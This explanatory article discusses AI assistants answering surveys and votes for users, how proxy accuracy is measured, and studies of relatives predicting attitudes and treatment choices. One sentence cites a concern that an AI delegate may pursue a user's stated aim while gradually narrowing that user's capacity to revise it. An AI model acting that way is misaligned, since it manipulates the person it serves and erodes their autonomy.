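# AI agents that answer surveys, votes and consultations for their users

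## What it means to answer for someone else, and how accuracy is measured

In proxy reporting, one person answers questions about another person's views, wishes, health or behaviour. Survey agencies and hospitals have relied on it for decades, for example when one adult describes the jobs of a whole household or a daughter tells a doctor what her father would want. AI assistants that hold a user's messages and past choices can now do something similar when a survey, vote or public consultation reaches them before it reaches the user. Surveys, votes and consultations are all forms of *preference elicitation*, meaning any procedure for finding out what people want or think. A *proxy* is a person or system that answers in place of the person a question concerns, the *represented person*. An *AI proxy* is an AI system that answers for one identified person. To test a proxy, researchers usually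 put the same question to the represented person and compare the proxy's answer with that person's own answer, called the *self-report*.

*Can Your Spouse Accurately Report Your Activities?* (Triplett, 2010) gives three main reasons why surveys accept proxies. Some people are too young, too old or too ill to answer. Asking one person about a whole household is cheaper. Sometimes the proxy knows more, as when the partner who pays the bills reports the family's finances. An AI assistant appeals to its user mostly for the second reason, because it saves time, though the third might occasionally apply to an assistant with years of records.

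### Relaying, predicting and deciding

Suppose a city asks residents whether to close Mill Street to cars at weekends, and an AI assistant fills in the form for a resident called Ana. The city receives the same tick in the same box whether the assistant is relaying her answer, predicting it or deciding for her. If Ana wrote to her councillor last month in favour of the closure, the assistant can relay that view. Its possible errors are clerical, such as ticking the wrong box, relying on an outdated letter, or mistaking a view about weekdays for one about weekends. If she has never mentioned Mill Street, the assistant may predict a yes from records showing that she cycles to work and complains about traffic noise. That prediction can be wrong even when all the facts behind it are right. If Ana has told the assistant to deal with council business without bothering her, it is deciding, and she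 has given it some of her authority as well as the use of her name.

The difference between relaying someone's answer and predicting it is a matter of degree. *Development of consensus-based considerations for use of adult proxy reporting* (Lapin, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) describes the order of attempts recommended for FACIT, a family of questionnaires for people with chronic illness. The patient first tries to answer alone, then with help from a neutral person, then with help from someone familiar. A proxy answers only if those attempts fail. An assistant that drafts an answer and asks Ana to confirm it falls somewhere in the middle of that order.

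Deciding for someone needs a different test from predicting their answers, because a delegate can serve a person well while departing from what that person would have said. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compared AI advisors, coaches and delegates in a negotiation experiment. The delegate produced the highest welfare, but 107 participants preferred the advisor and 47 the delegate. Some who rejected the delegate cited trust and control. Neither good outcomes nor accurate predictions show whether people want a machine to decide for them.

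### Which answer the proxy should be aiming at

Even a plain prediction has to specify what it is predicting. Ana might say yes to the closure if a canvasser stopped her today. She might say no after an evening's discussion with neighbours in which she learned that the bus would no longer stop outside her mother's flat. The closure might also be good for her whatever she says, if it brought weekend trade to the café she part-owns.

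A proxy can get one of these right and the others wrong. An assistant with a full record of Ana's habits is well placed to guess the answer she would give today, but it will get her considered answer wrong if her messages never mention the bus stop. A neighbour who knows the bus routes could guess her considered answer but get today's wrong. An accountant might be right about the café but wrong about both answers Ana would give.

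Researchers who want answers from a particular perspective have to ask for it. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), a study of how to collect preferences for training AI, prompts a language model to predict which of two responses a user described in a profile would prefer, not which one the model itself prefers or which is objectively best. Health research has had the same problem for longer. The US and European drug regulators define a proxy as someone who responds as if they were the patient, but Lapin and colleagues found that only 12 of 39 guidance documents and questionnaires gave any instruction on whose perspective to take. The EQ-5D, a widely used health questionnaire, has two proxy versions, one for the caregiver's own view of the patient and one for how the caregiver thinks the patient would answer.

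*Self-reported quality of life in progressive cognitive decline* summarises a meta-analysis of dementia studies in which carers who gave their own view differed from patients' self-reports by 0.53 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.25 for carers who tried to answer as the patient. A comparison that doesn't record which of these the carer did will mix differences of opinion with errors in prediction.

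Predicting a person's considered answer is harder, because that answer may not exist yet. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which uses a language model to help people work out their preferences in dialogue, builds on research showing that people form preferences in unfamiliar situations through reflection. On that view, a proxy would have to predict both Ana's initial opinion and how reflection would change it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) addresses what is good for a person, drawing on the distinction in behavioural economics between what people choose and the conditions under which the choice benefits them. It also raises a concern specific to delegates, that an AI system may pursue a person's stated aim while gradually narrowing that person's capacity to revise it. A proxy's predictions could then improve over time partly because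 its user had become less able to change their mind.

Most studies of proxies measure accuracy against what the person would say now, because that is the target a researcher can check by asking. Checking is also necessary because people are poor judges of which proxy suits them. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared an AI agent that used people's stated preferences with one that used their revealed preferences. The revealed-preference agent did at least as well for about three-quarters of participants, but many people still delegated to the worse agent. Since 82% of participants picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, the mistakes seem to have come mainly from wrong expectations.

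### Agreement, and agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is *raw agreement*: the share of questions on which the proxy and the self-report give the same answer. It is easy to understand and easy to misread. As the blog post *Why kappa?* (2022) explains, whenever answers are far from an even split, two sets of ratings will agree often by chance alone. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, *kappa*:

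$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each side uses each answer. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect.

Suppose 100 residents answer the Mill Street question, and 90 say yes and 10 say no. A proxy that says yes for everybody agrees with 90 of them without knowing anything about any of them. Chance agreement is the probability that the proxy and a resident both say yes plus the probability that both say no, which is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Kappa is therefore (0.9 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 0.

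Another proxy says no for ten residents and is right about five of them, which is half of the dissenters. It also agrees with 90 people (85 yes, 5 no), but chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. If the city had been evenly divided and the proxy had said yes for half the residents, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8. Kappa therefore depends on how evenly the answers are split, so comparing kappas from questions with very different splits is risky.

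Kappa can also mislead if a researcher pools questions before calculating it. For example, 90 of the 100 residents might say yes to the first question and 90 might say no to a second, while a proxy gives everyone the more common answer to each. Half of the 200 self-reports and half of the proxy's 200 answers are then yes, so chance agreement is 0.5. Observed agreement is still 0.9, so kappa is 0.8, even though it is 0 when calculated for each question separately.

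Exact matching is too strict for the many surveys that ask for a rating instead of a yes or no. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) take the average distance between the person's answer and the proxy's, divide it by the range of the scale, and subtract the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the proxy says 6, accuracy is 0.833. Even answers drawn at random get a fairly high score on this measure, 0.629 across their 19 studies.

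### Telling people apart and telling questions apart

A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. There are two ways to calculate it for proxies from the same data, and they test different kinds of knowledge.

*Correlation across people* compares the proxy's answers to one question with the self-reports of everyone who answered it. It is high when the proxy gives more favourable answers for people who are more in favour. *Correlation across questions* compares the proxy's answers for one person with that person's own answers over many questions. It is high when the proxy gives more favourable answers to the proposals that person likes more. Psychologists who study how well people judge each other's characters call the first trait accuracy and the second profile accuracy, terms set out in *Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities*.

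Correlation across questions can be high even when a proxy knows nothing specific about the person it answers for, because people resemble each other. If residents rate clean drinking water around 7, longer library hours around 5 and higher parking charges around 2, a proxy that answers 7, 5 and 2 for every resident will correlate strongly with nearly all of them. *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?*, a study of first impressions, therefore separates normative accuracy, which comes from knowing the average person, from distinctive accuracy, which comes from knowing the particular person being judged.

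In practice, the two correlations differ widely. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested *digital twins*, language models given data about a real person and asked to answer as that person. Most of the twins' correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were within the range of a random baseline. Their correlations across questions were medium to large. Anyone who reports a correlation for a proxy ought to say which kind it is.

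Correlation across people also has a limitation, because it ignores whether the answers are too high or too low overall. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A proxy that answers 3 for both and a proxy that answers 3 and 5 are each off by one point per person, but only the second ranks the two people correctly. The second would be more useful to a city deciding which residents to invite to a meeting, though in this example the first gives a better estimate of average support because its errors cancel.

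*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) splits every answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. A proxy can be right about the average, and even about how widely people's answers spread around it, while assigning the deviations to the wrong people. Shuffling its predictions for a question among the participants would change neither the average nor the spread. The paper reviews 52 empirical papers that used language models as stand-ins for people. Only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions, and none of the six reported how well the average answer alone would have done.

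### What a proxy has to beat

An accuracy score means little without baselines to compare it with. At least three are needed: random answers, the most common answer to each question, and a guess from the person's demographics. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports all three for 1,052 participants and 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey. Random guessing matched 35% of answers, the most common answer matched 59.3%, and a language model that knew only each person's demographics matched 60.4%, only 1.1 percentage points more than the most common answer.

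The demographic guess can be made without a language model. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) uses a lookup table that gives the distribution of answers among people with the same characteristics, or among a broader group when too few people match. It builds the table from one half of the respondents and tests it on the other, so that no one's own answer is used to predict that answer.

Two further baselines are particularly suited to AI proxies. One is the *model prior*, the answer a language model tends to give when it knows nothing about the person. Peng and colleagues measure it by sending the same prompt, with no personal data, for every participant. The second baseline reuses the person's own answer to the most similar earlier question. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, tried two versions of this in surveys about automated and light electric vehicles.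 The language models mostly did better, but their advantage shrank when fewer answers were known, and in one survey it disappeared. If the same happened with Ana's assistant, its prediction of her views on Mill Street would be little more accurate than repeating what she once said about another street.

The top of the range is *test-retest consistency*, how often people repeat their own answer when a researcher asks again later. In Park and colleagues' study it was 79.5% after two weeks. Many studies divide a proxy's accuracy by this figure, which is reasonable because a proxy can't be expected to match an answer the person wouldn't repeat. But the ratio makes proxies look better than they are, since always giving the most common answer, which takes no information about anyone, scores 59.3%, or 75% of human consistency. Park and colleagues' best prompted simulation scored 72.8%, or 92% of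 human consistency, but that is only about two-thirds of the way from the most common answer's score to the retest score.

A proxy's raw agreement with people's answers can also exceed their retest agreement, so the retest is not a true ceiling. Suppose each person leans toward yes or no on a question and has an 80% chance of giving that answer each time they are asked. Two answers from the same person then match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A proxy that always gives the answer each person leans toward matches a single answer 80% of the time, so its agreement divided by the retest agreement is 1.18. The ratio exceeds 1 because the retest compares two noisy answers, while the proxy comparison includes only one. A ratio above 1 would therefore not mean that the proxy understood people better than they understood themselves.

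### The self-report as an imperfect standard

All of these measures treat the person's own answer as correct, but that answer is often too unstable to serve as a standard. Ahn and colleagues analysed a dataset in which people answered the same questions again after about four weeks, and found that 61.2% of the variation around the average answer persisted and 38.8% was noise.

Some of the noise may come from people who had no view. The political scientist Philip Converse argued this in 1964, using a panel of Americans who answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. He looked at people who had changed sides between the first two rounds. If they were answering at random, their second answers would not predict their third. This fitted the data almost perfectly on one question, about the government's role in power and housing. Survey researchers call answers given without a real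 view *non-attitudes*. A 1974 reply, *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, used the same panel data and rejected the claim that only 20 to 30% of the public had true attitudes, partly because a real attitude can produce different answers at different times.

The dispute matters for proxies because a proxy has nothing to predict if Ana has no view about Mill Street. If she has a weak view, a good proxy could at least report which way she leans and how strongly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for the human ratings that developers use to train language models. It treats someone who picks the same option in 75% of contexts as having a measurable weak preference rather than none. The distinction can change the outcome, since removing the most inconsistent raters from one dataset of harm ratings reversed the majority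 verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

People also form their answers partly from how a question is worded. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the classic finding that "90% survival" and "10% mortality" lead to different choices, though the facts are identical. In Zhang and Ma's tests, the digital twins that ran on DeepSeek models were equally cautious whether a problem was framed as gains or losses, while the human participants shifted. This is an error if the twins are meant to match people's self-reported answers, but it may not be if they are meant to match what people would say after thinking it over.

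People also shade some answers to look good. Triplett notes that when a spouse's report of someone's leisure activities differs from the person's own, the researcher doesn't know which is right, because the spouse may be unaware of an activity or the person may be overstating a respectable one. Some surveys use proxy questions to get around this shading. The results are mixed, though, and *Unraveling honest responding*, a review of these methods, warns that proxies struggle with emotions and attitudes because they can't observe them. Opinions on a street closure present the same difficulty, and they can't be checked against a record, as a museum visit can be against a ticket stub.

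Ghafouri and colleagues list four signs that an answer reflects a genuine preference: it stays the same over time, it doesn't change when the question is reworded, it predicts what the person does, and it fits with their related views. A researcher could check a self-report for these signs before scoring a proxy against it. But a steady answer may still rest on an unusual reading of the question, which repeating the question won't reveal. Adding a "don't know" option also shifts survey results dramatically, so some people who pick a side when the option is missing would rather not pick one. None of the measures above gives a proxy credit for leaving a question blank, though that may be the most accurate response when Ana has never considered the question.

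## Relatives and friends reporting attitudes in surveys

Government household surveys use proxies on the largest scale. The US Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate, lets any household member aged 15 or over answer for everyone in the household, though its interviewers prefer someone who knows the others well, according to the Census Bureau's *Information for Respondents*. The Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP) follows households for several years and asks about their income and benefits. Its interviewers try to speak to every adult and accept a proxy only for people who are out, unable or unwilling to answer. Even so, proxies give about a third of the adult interviews in SIPP and nearly half of those in the CPS, according to *Are proxy interviews associated with biased earnings reports?*, which links SIPP answers to tax records.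 Over a single year, proxies reported earnings for about half of SIPP respondents in at least one month and for 16% in every month.

Proxies are common mainly because a second visit to interview an absent husband costs money, and he may be out again. The pressure to accept them is probably growing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that CPS response rates, in percent, fell from the low 90s to the upper 60s over 15 years. As fewer households respond, survey agencies have more reason to take answers from whoever opens the door.

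Both surveys ask mostly about jobs, pay and benefits. Proxy reports of opinions matter more to sociologists who study social influence. They often ask people what their friends think and then check whether friends seem to think alike. If people attribute their own opinions to their friends, sociologists using this method will find influence where there is none, so a few researchers have asked the friends directly.

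### What close contacts know about each other's views

*Explaining the "Accuracy" of Proxy-Reports on Attitudes towards Immigrants in Germany* (Jäger, 2005) used a telephone survey from 2002. Interviewers asked randomly selected adults in German cities to name up to five people with whom they had discussed important matters in the past six months. They then asked whether each of these people thought immigration by ethnic Germans from Eastern Europe and by asylum-seekers should be unrestricted, restricted or completely stopped. They also asked for contact details, rang as many of the named people as they could, and put the same questions to them. This produced 1,693 pairs.

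The proxies matched the other person's own answer in 62.9% of pairs on ethnic Germans and 56.8% on asylum-seekers. But about 74% and 69% of the people they described chose "restricted" for themselves, so answering "restricted" for everyone would have produced a match 11 or 12 percentage points more often. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.13 for ethnic Germans and 0.08 for asylum-seekers. The same respondents did far better on facts, with a kappa of 0.67 for the other person's education and 0.51 for age, or 0.96 for age with partial credit for near misses.

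However, the proxies' totals were nearly right. They put 70.6% of their contacts in the "restricted" camp on ethnic Germans, compared with 73.8% when the contacts answered for themselves, and their totals for the other two answers were within about two points. One would expect this if many proxies were giving their own opinions, because the proxies and the people they described came from much the same population. The totals would not match if the proxies as a group differed from the people they answered for. This might happen when one language model answers for thousands of users and relies on the same prior each time.

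Jäger tried to explain the accuracy in two ways, first by looking for the conditions under which the two answers matched. Proxies did better when their contacts agreed with one another, and somewhat better when most of their contacts knew each other well. Emotional closeness made no clear difference by itself. Weekly contact helped on the question about ethnic Germans, but mainly in relationships that the respondent called "not so close". Oddly, people who had talked with a contact about relations between Germans and foreigners were less likely to report that contact's view on ethnic Germans correctly, unless they thought the topic very important. Talking made no difference on the question about asylum-seekers.

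The finding about like-minded contacts is weaker evidence than it seems that proxies know individuals' views. When most people favour restriction, most like-minded circles will consist almost entirely of people who do, so a proxy who describes their general mood will be right about most of their members.

The second approach was to examine which attitudes the proxy's report reflected, rather than whether the answers matched. Jäger put all the attitudes on a common scale and estimated how much the report varied with each one, holding the others constant.

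| Predictor of the proxy's report | Ethnic Germans | Asylum-seekers |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy's own view on immigration | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Proxy's own general attitude to foreigners | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Other person's general attitude to foreigners | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Other person's view on immigration | 0.08 | 0.02 |

On both questions, the proxy's own view on immigration carried about three times as much weight as the other person's general attitude to foreigners, and far more than the other person's view on immigration. The proxies had some idea whether a friend was well disposed to foreigners, but very little idea what that friend thought about admitting asylum-seekers. Jäger therefore recommends that researchers who have to use proxies ask them about general dispositions and interview the friends themselves about anything more specific.

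The 0.43 weight on the proxy's own view probably overstates how much proxies used that view as evidence. Friends tend to be alike, and a single self-report is a noisy measure of what someone thinks, so part of the weight may reflect real similarity that the friend's own answers failed to capture. The questionnaire may also have encouraged proxies to start from their own views, because it introduced the proxy question by reminding them that they had discussed opinions on these two groups "a short while ago", when they had given their own.

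Goel, Mason and Watts (2010), in *Real and Perceived Attitude Agreement in Social Networks*, asked friends on Facebook about their own political attitudes and what they believed their friends' attitudes were. Friends' attitudes were fairly similar, but friends disagreed more than they thought. *What Your Friends Don't Know About You* (Goel, 2010), a summary of the work, reports that friends who disagreed on an issue were unaware of it about 60% of the time, and that even close friends who discussed politics were typically unaware of their differences.

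### How a proxy arrives at an answer

A proxy can start with what they have seen or heard, though for opinions this is mostly what they have heard. *Predicting Others' Behavioral Frequencies* by Bickart, Phillips and colleagues summarises a 1995 study by Menon and colleagues, who found that partners' reports about each other agreed more closely when the partners had discussed a subject or taken part in an activity together. Discussion and shared activity made proxies more likely to recall particular occasions, as people do when they report on themselves, and improved the inferences they made when they recalled none.

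In *Cognitive Dynamics of Proxy Responding*, Schwarz and Wellens (1994) report on telephone interviews with 200 pairs of partners in Illinois. Self and proxy answers about attitudes correlated at 0.47 on average for couples who discussed the subject more and 0.38 for those who discussed it less. The correlations varied widely by topic. Among the couples who talked more, the correlation was 0.84 for opinions of the National Rifle Association and 0.12 for opinions of environmental groups.

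Jäger's odd result is hard to reconcile with this, unless it depends on what people say in these conversations. Cowan and Baldassarri (2018), in *It could turn ugly*, found that Americans hide their political attitudes specifically from people they disagree with. A proxy who relies on what they have been told therefore lacks evidence in the very cases where their own view would mislead them, and may mistake silence for agreement.

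When proxies cannot recall a relevant remark or occasion, they often infer a person's attitude from that person's character. Schwarz and Wellens describe an experiment in which people thought aloud while reporting their own or someone else's view of groups such as labour unions and the Ku Klux Klan. In self-reports, 42.1% of the responses drew on features of the group and 14% on features of the person whose view was being reported. In proxy reports, 11.1% drew on the group and 37.5% on the person.

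Inferring people's attitudes from their character makes them look more consistent than they are. In one of Schwarz and Wellens's experiments, 132 shoppers in Mannheim rated either their own or their spouse's liking for three German parties. Among those who rated themselves, liking for the conservative Christian Democrats was almost unrelated to liking for the Social Democrats (a correlation of −0.07). Among those who rated a spouse, the correlation was −0.57, meaning that the more they thought their spouse liked one party, the less they tended to think the spouse liked the other. Most of the shoppers were women, so the self-reports describe mainly women and the proxy reports mainly men, whose party loyalties may have been more consistent.

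A smaller study of 20 couples avoided this problem because both partners reported on themselves and on each other. It compared answers to general questions, such as interest in politics, with answers to specific ones, such as following election campaigns. For six of eight topics, the general and specific answers were more closely related in proxy reports than in self-reports, though only the difference on politics was clearly significant on its own. Attitudes to the Christian Democrats and to their leader, Helmut Kohl, were more closely related in self-reports.

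The same habit would explain why Jäger found the two proxy reports more alike for contacts with whom the respondent had discussed the topic. Jäger suggests that people remember having talked about foreigners but not what the other person said about each group, so they fall back on a general impression. A partner who knows that Ana cycles and votes Green could likewise infer that she wants Mill Street closed to cars, and miss her worry about the bus stop outside her mother's flat. This is why Schwarz and Wellens warn against treating consistent proxy reports as accurate.

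Proxies can also use their own view as evidence of the other person's, which psychologists call *projection*. Bickart and colleagues cite work from 1986 by Davis, Hoch and Ragsdale for the idea that people start from their own preferences or behaviour and adjust. Researchers disagree about how common projection is. Jäger notes that the think-aloud studies found less of it than researchers had long assumed, but in Jäger's own data the proxy's opinion was by far the best predictor. These findings may be compatible, since people thinking aloud can only mention the influences they notice, and someone who finds an answer obvious may not notice that it reflects their own view.

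### When projection helps and when it hurts

Projection is often sensible. People tend to live with and befriend people like themselves, so one's own opinion is real evidence about theirs. Suppose Ana's partner Ben has to rate the closure of Mill Street for her on a scale from 1 to 7. His estimate can be written as

$$\hat{y} = w x + (1 - w)\,c$$

where $x$ is Ben's own rating, $c$ is the rating that his other evidence points to (what Ana has said, what kind of person she is), and $w$ is the weight he gives to his own view, between 0 and 1. If Ben's own rating is 6, his other evidence suggests 4 and $w$ is 0.5, he will answer 5. If Ana's own answer is 6, projection has cut his error from two points to one. If her answer is 2, it has raised the error from two points to three.

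Whether projection pays on average depends on how alike the two people in each pair are. The simplest case is one in which proxies know nothing particular about the other person, so that $c$ is just the average answer. Measure every view as a distance from that average, in standard deviations, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the views of the two people in a pair. The average squared error is then

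$$E\left[(wx - y)^2\right] = w^2 - 2w\rho + 1$$

where $y$ is the other person's own answer. Giving everyone the average answer ($w = 0$) produces an error of 1. The best weight is $\rho$ itself, and projection beats the average answer as long as $w$ is less than $2\rho$.

For couples whose views correlate at 0.6, a proxy who simply reports their own view has an error of 0.8, and one who gives it a weight of 0.6 has an error of 0.64. Both are more accurate than guessing the average answer. For acquaintances whose views correlate at 0.2, a proxy who reports their own view has an error of 1.6, and even a weight of 0.5 gives an error of 1.05, slightly worse than guessing the average. Jäger's weights of 0.43 and 0.49 are not quite the same as $w$, but if proxies did weight their own views that heavily and had no other evidence, the correlation would have to be above roughly 0.2 to 0.25 for projection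 to improve their answers.

Projection also makes the Illinois couples' correlations hard to interpret. Suppose partners' real views correlate at 0.5. Proxies who know nothing about their partners' views and project their own will then give answers that correlate at 0.5 with their partners' real views, however heavily they weight their own. An average of 0.47 could therefore come from couples who know each other's views, or from couples who have similar views and assume that they do.

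The cases where two people disagree are a better test of how well a proxy knows the other person's views. If two friends agree on 75 of 100 yes-or-no issues, a proxy who always gives their own view will be right 75 times. A proxy who recognises 68 of the 75 agreements and, in line with Goel's figure, 10 of the 25 disagreements will be right 78 times, only three more. If the friends agreed on just 50 issues, a proxy who gave their own view would do no better than tossing a coin, while one with the same rates of recognition would be right about 65 times. Raw agreement among close friends is therefore a poor guide to how a proxy would do for someone with different views. Relatives who have to predict a patient's treatment choices face the same problem with more at stake.

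### Behaviour and facts

The couples' data don't fit a ranking in which proxies report facts best, behaviour less well and attitudes worst. In the Illinois telephone interviews, reports of behaviour that couples discussed more correlated at 0.49, almost the same as the 0.47 for attitudes. In face-to-face interviews, the correlation was 0.60 for attitudes and 0.32 for behaviour. Projection might explain some of this, since a couple may well share a view of labour unions without missing the same days of work.

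Whether the proxy was present for the activity matters more. In the face-to-face interviews, partners' reports of activities such as drinking beer and watching television correlated at 0.78 on average when they did them together more often, and at 0.29 when they did them together less often. Katz, Luck and Fulton (2022), in *Lessons Learned from Conducting Paired Cognitive Interview Studies*, found something similar when they interviewed pairs from the same household for two CPS supplements. Questions about using email and text messages had some of the highest match rates, while fewer than half of the pairs matched on whether the other person looked at health records online. Unrelated housemates did slightly better than relatives, but this may be chance because the two studies had only 21 and 14 pairs.

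Researchers can sometimes check a proxy's report of behaviour against an independent record. Bickart and colleagues had 90 couples search for holiday options on separate computers, which logged every option they opened, and then asked each partner how many options the other had looked at. People tended to underestimate the number, and they were less accurate when the question invited them to count than when it invited them to estimate. In a second experiment, on everyday behaviour, people were more accurate when the relationship was closer and when the behaviour was more regular.

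Government records allow the same check on a much larger scale, and proxies do better in it than might be expected. Moore (2010), in *Proxy Reports*, a Census Bureau study first presented in 1990, compared SIPP answers with the records of eight benefit programmes in up to four states. The study covered about 7,550 people for the federal programmes and 5,200 for the state ones. Proxies missed significantly more benefits than self-respondents in both rounds of interviews for only one programme, a cash benefit for families with children. For social security pensions, self-respondents were significantly more likely than proxies to report a benefit they were not receiving. Moore's 1988 review of earlier research had already concluded that proxies had not been shown to be worse.

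The gap was small partly because the self-reports were bad. In the second round, people answering for themselves failed to report the family benefit 48% of the time when records showed that they received it. Moore suspects that neither group was searching its memory. If both were estimating from limited knowledge and rough rules, the self-respondents' better knowledge would have made little difference. Some of Schwarz and Wellens's results fit this account. Partners' reports of how many books one of them had read for pleasure correlated at only 0.14 for a recent period but at 0.84 for a longer and more distant one, presumably because the reader was also guessing about the longer period.

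Moore's result doesn't carry over to attitudes. A proxy can report someone's benefits as accurately as that person does, because an agency's files can show either of them to be wrong. For an opinion, the person's own answer is the standard, so a proxy can only match it or fall short, even if the person answered carelessly.

### Who ends up with a proxy

Ordinary surveys don't assign proxies at random. The people who answer the door differ from the people who are out, and this can hide real errors or create apparent ones. In the second round of Moore's data on the family benefit, proxies failed to report the benefit for 75% of the people who received it, against 48% for self-respondents. Yet proxies had the lower error rate overall, 0.7% against 1.3%, because only 19 of about 1,800 people with proxies were recipients, compared with 91 of 3,400 self-respondents, and "no" was the right answer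 for everyone else. The 75% is a rough figure because it is based on only 19 recipients.

The tax-record study of SIPP found that proxies caused no substantial bias in the reported earnings of married people but a significant downward bias for single women. Married couples often manage their money together and also use proxies more, so an average over all proxy interviews consists largely of the people for whom proxies work best. *Response Errors in Labor Surveys* (1987) points out that a simple difference between self and proxy reports is not evidence that the two groups report differently. After modelling how men came to have a proxy, it still found differences in how the two groups reported earnings, as well as large selection effects. Such controls help only as far as the model of who gets a proxy is right.

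Attitude studies have a different selection problem, which probably makes proxies look better than they are. Jäger could use only pairs in which the respondent had given contact details and interviewers had reached the other person. These pairs were closer, had known each other longer and were in touch more often than the full set of relationships that respondents named. Respondents who gave false telephone numbers were less accurate about the contacts interviewers did reach. Schwarz and Wellens planned to recruit 200 couples from a single survey, but very few volunteered once they learned that the researchers would check whether partners agreed, so the team had to recruit from several surveys. The 271 couples who took part agreed with each other more than couples in other studies had. Those who declined presumably include couples who doubt that they know each other's views, and an ordinary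 household survey would accept proxy answers from them too.

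## Relatives predicting a patient's treatment choices

Hospitals ask relatives to answer for patients who are unconscious, confused or too ill to decide. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, report that roughly a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide when an important treatment decision comes up. The patient's own earlier statements usually take priority, ideally in an *advance directive*, a document stating what treatment they would want if they lost that capacity. Most people never write one, and many directives are too vague for the decision at hand. A relative or friend, called a *surrogate*, then has to decide as the patient would have, which is called *substituted judgment*. If nobody knows enough about the patient to do that, the surrogate should choose whatever would benefit the patient most, which is called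 the *best-interests* standard.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction*, a paper on extending these ideas to children, splits substituted judgment into a factual question (what would this patient have chosen?) and an ethical claim (that doctors ought to act on the answer). Research on surrogates' accuracy addresses only the factual question.

### How often surrogates are right

Researchers test surrogates, the people who would decide for a patient, on patients who can still make their own decisions, because someone in a coma can't confirm a prediction. In one scenario, the patient imagines having had a major stroke and spent several months in a coma on a breathing machine, with little prospect of waking. The patient says whether doctors should try to restart their heart if it stopped, and the surrogate separately predicts the answer. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should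 Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise a systematic review of 16 such studies, which used 151 scenarios and collected 19,526 paired answers from 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Several studies found that physicians were less accurate than surrogates.

A rule that ignores who the patient is makes a fairer comparison than a coin toss, which would be right half the time. Shalowitz and colleagues built such a rule from opinion polls. It predicts that patients will want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and will otherwise refuse it. For scenarios that gave no numbers, they went by whether the wording of the prognosis was positive or negative. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates facing the same scenarios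 in 78.4%. Both figures are above 68% probably because the scenarios that allowed a comparison were easier, with familiar situations such as coma. Surrogates may still have known things the rule missed, since the two could have been right about different patients, but any such knowledge didn't make them more accurate overall.

Surrogates could be less accurate at a real bedside than in the standard test. Shalowitz and colleagues note that real surrogates are under stress and have to take in unfamiliar medical facts. Preferences can also change over time, and *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their treatment preferences unpredictably. In the standard test the patient and surrogate answer at around the same time, while a real surrogate may be relying on a conversation from years ago.

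The results are similar for dementia, where families often have years of warning. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71% across studies, about half of which fell between 64% and 75%. The range was 33% to 100%, but both extremes come from one study of 14 pairs. Its researchers showed some surrogates a video of a patient with advanced dementia and gave the others only a spoken description. All eight surrogates in the video group predicted correctly, compared with a third of the others. There were only three kinds of care to choose from, so the video may have led patients and surrogates to the same choice. The median is also only a rough summary, because some studies asked about specific treatments and others about values or residential care.

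### How a stroke study reached 96% agreement

Surrogates appear to do much better in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues, 2013). The team interviewed 200 patients who were in a Michigan emergency department for reasons other than a stroke, along with the relative or friend who had come with each of them. Each pair considered four choices that a stroke patient might face. The first was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and 96% of the surrogates gave the same answer as the patient.

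That figure comes from 191 pairs in which patient and surrogate both chose the drug, one pair in which both refused it, and eight pairs that disagreed, four in each direction. So 195 of the 200 patients and 195 of the 200 surrogates chose the drug. The agreement expected by chance is 0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025, or about 0.951. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.951)/(1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. If the surrogate of the one correctly identified refuser had guessed the other way, kappa would have been slightly below zero.

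The study's counts also show how accurate surrogates would have been if they had always given the patients' more common answer, and how many of the patients who gave the less common answer the surrogates identified.

| Choice | Agreement | Kappa | Agreement from always giving the common answer | Minority patients identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug or no treatment | 96% | 0.18 | 97.5% | 1 of 5 |
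| Drug or clot-removal procedure | 87% | 0.07 | 90.5% | 2 of 19 |
| Drug or standard trial of a new treatment | 74% | 0.11 | 78.5% | 9 of 43 |
| Drug or trial that shifts patients to the better arm | 49% | −0.02 | 58% | 41 of 84 |

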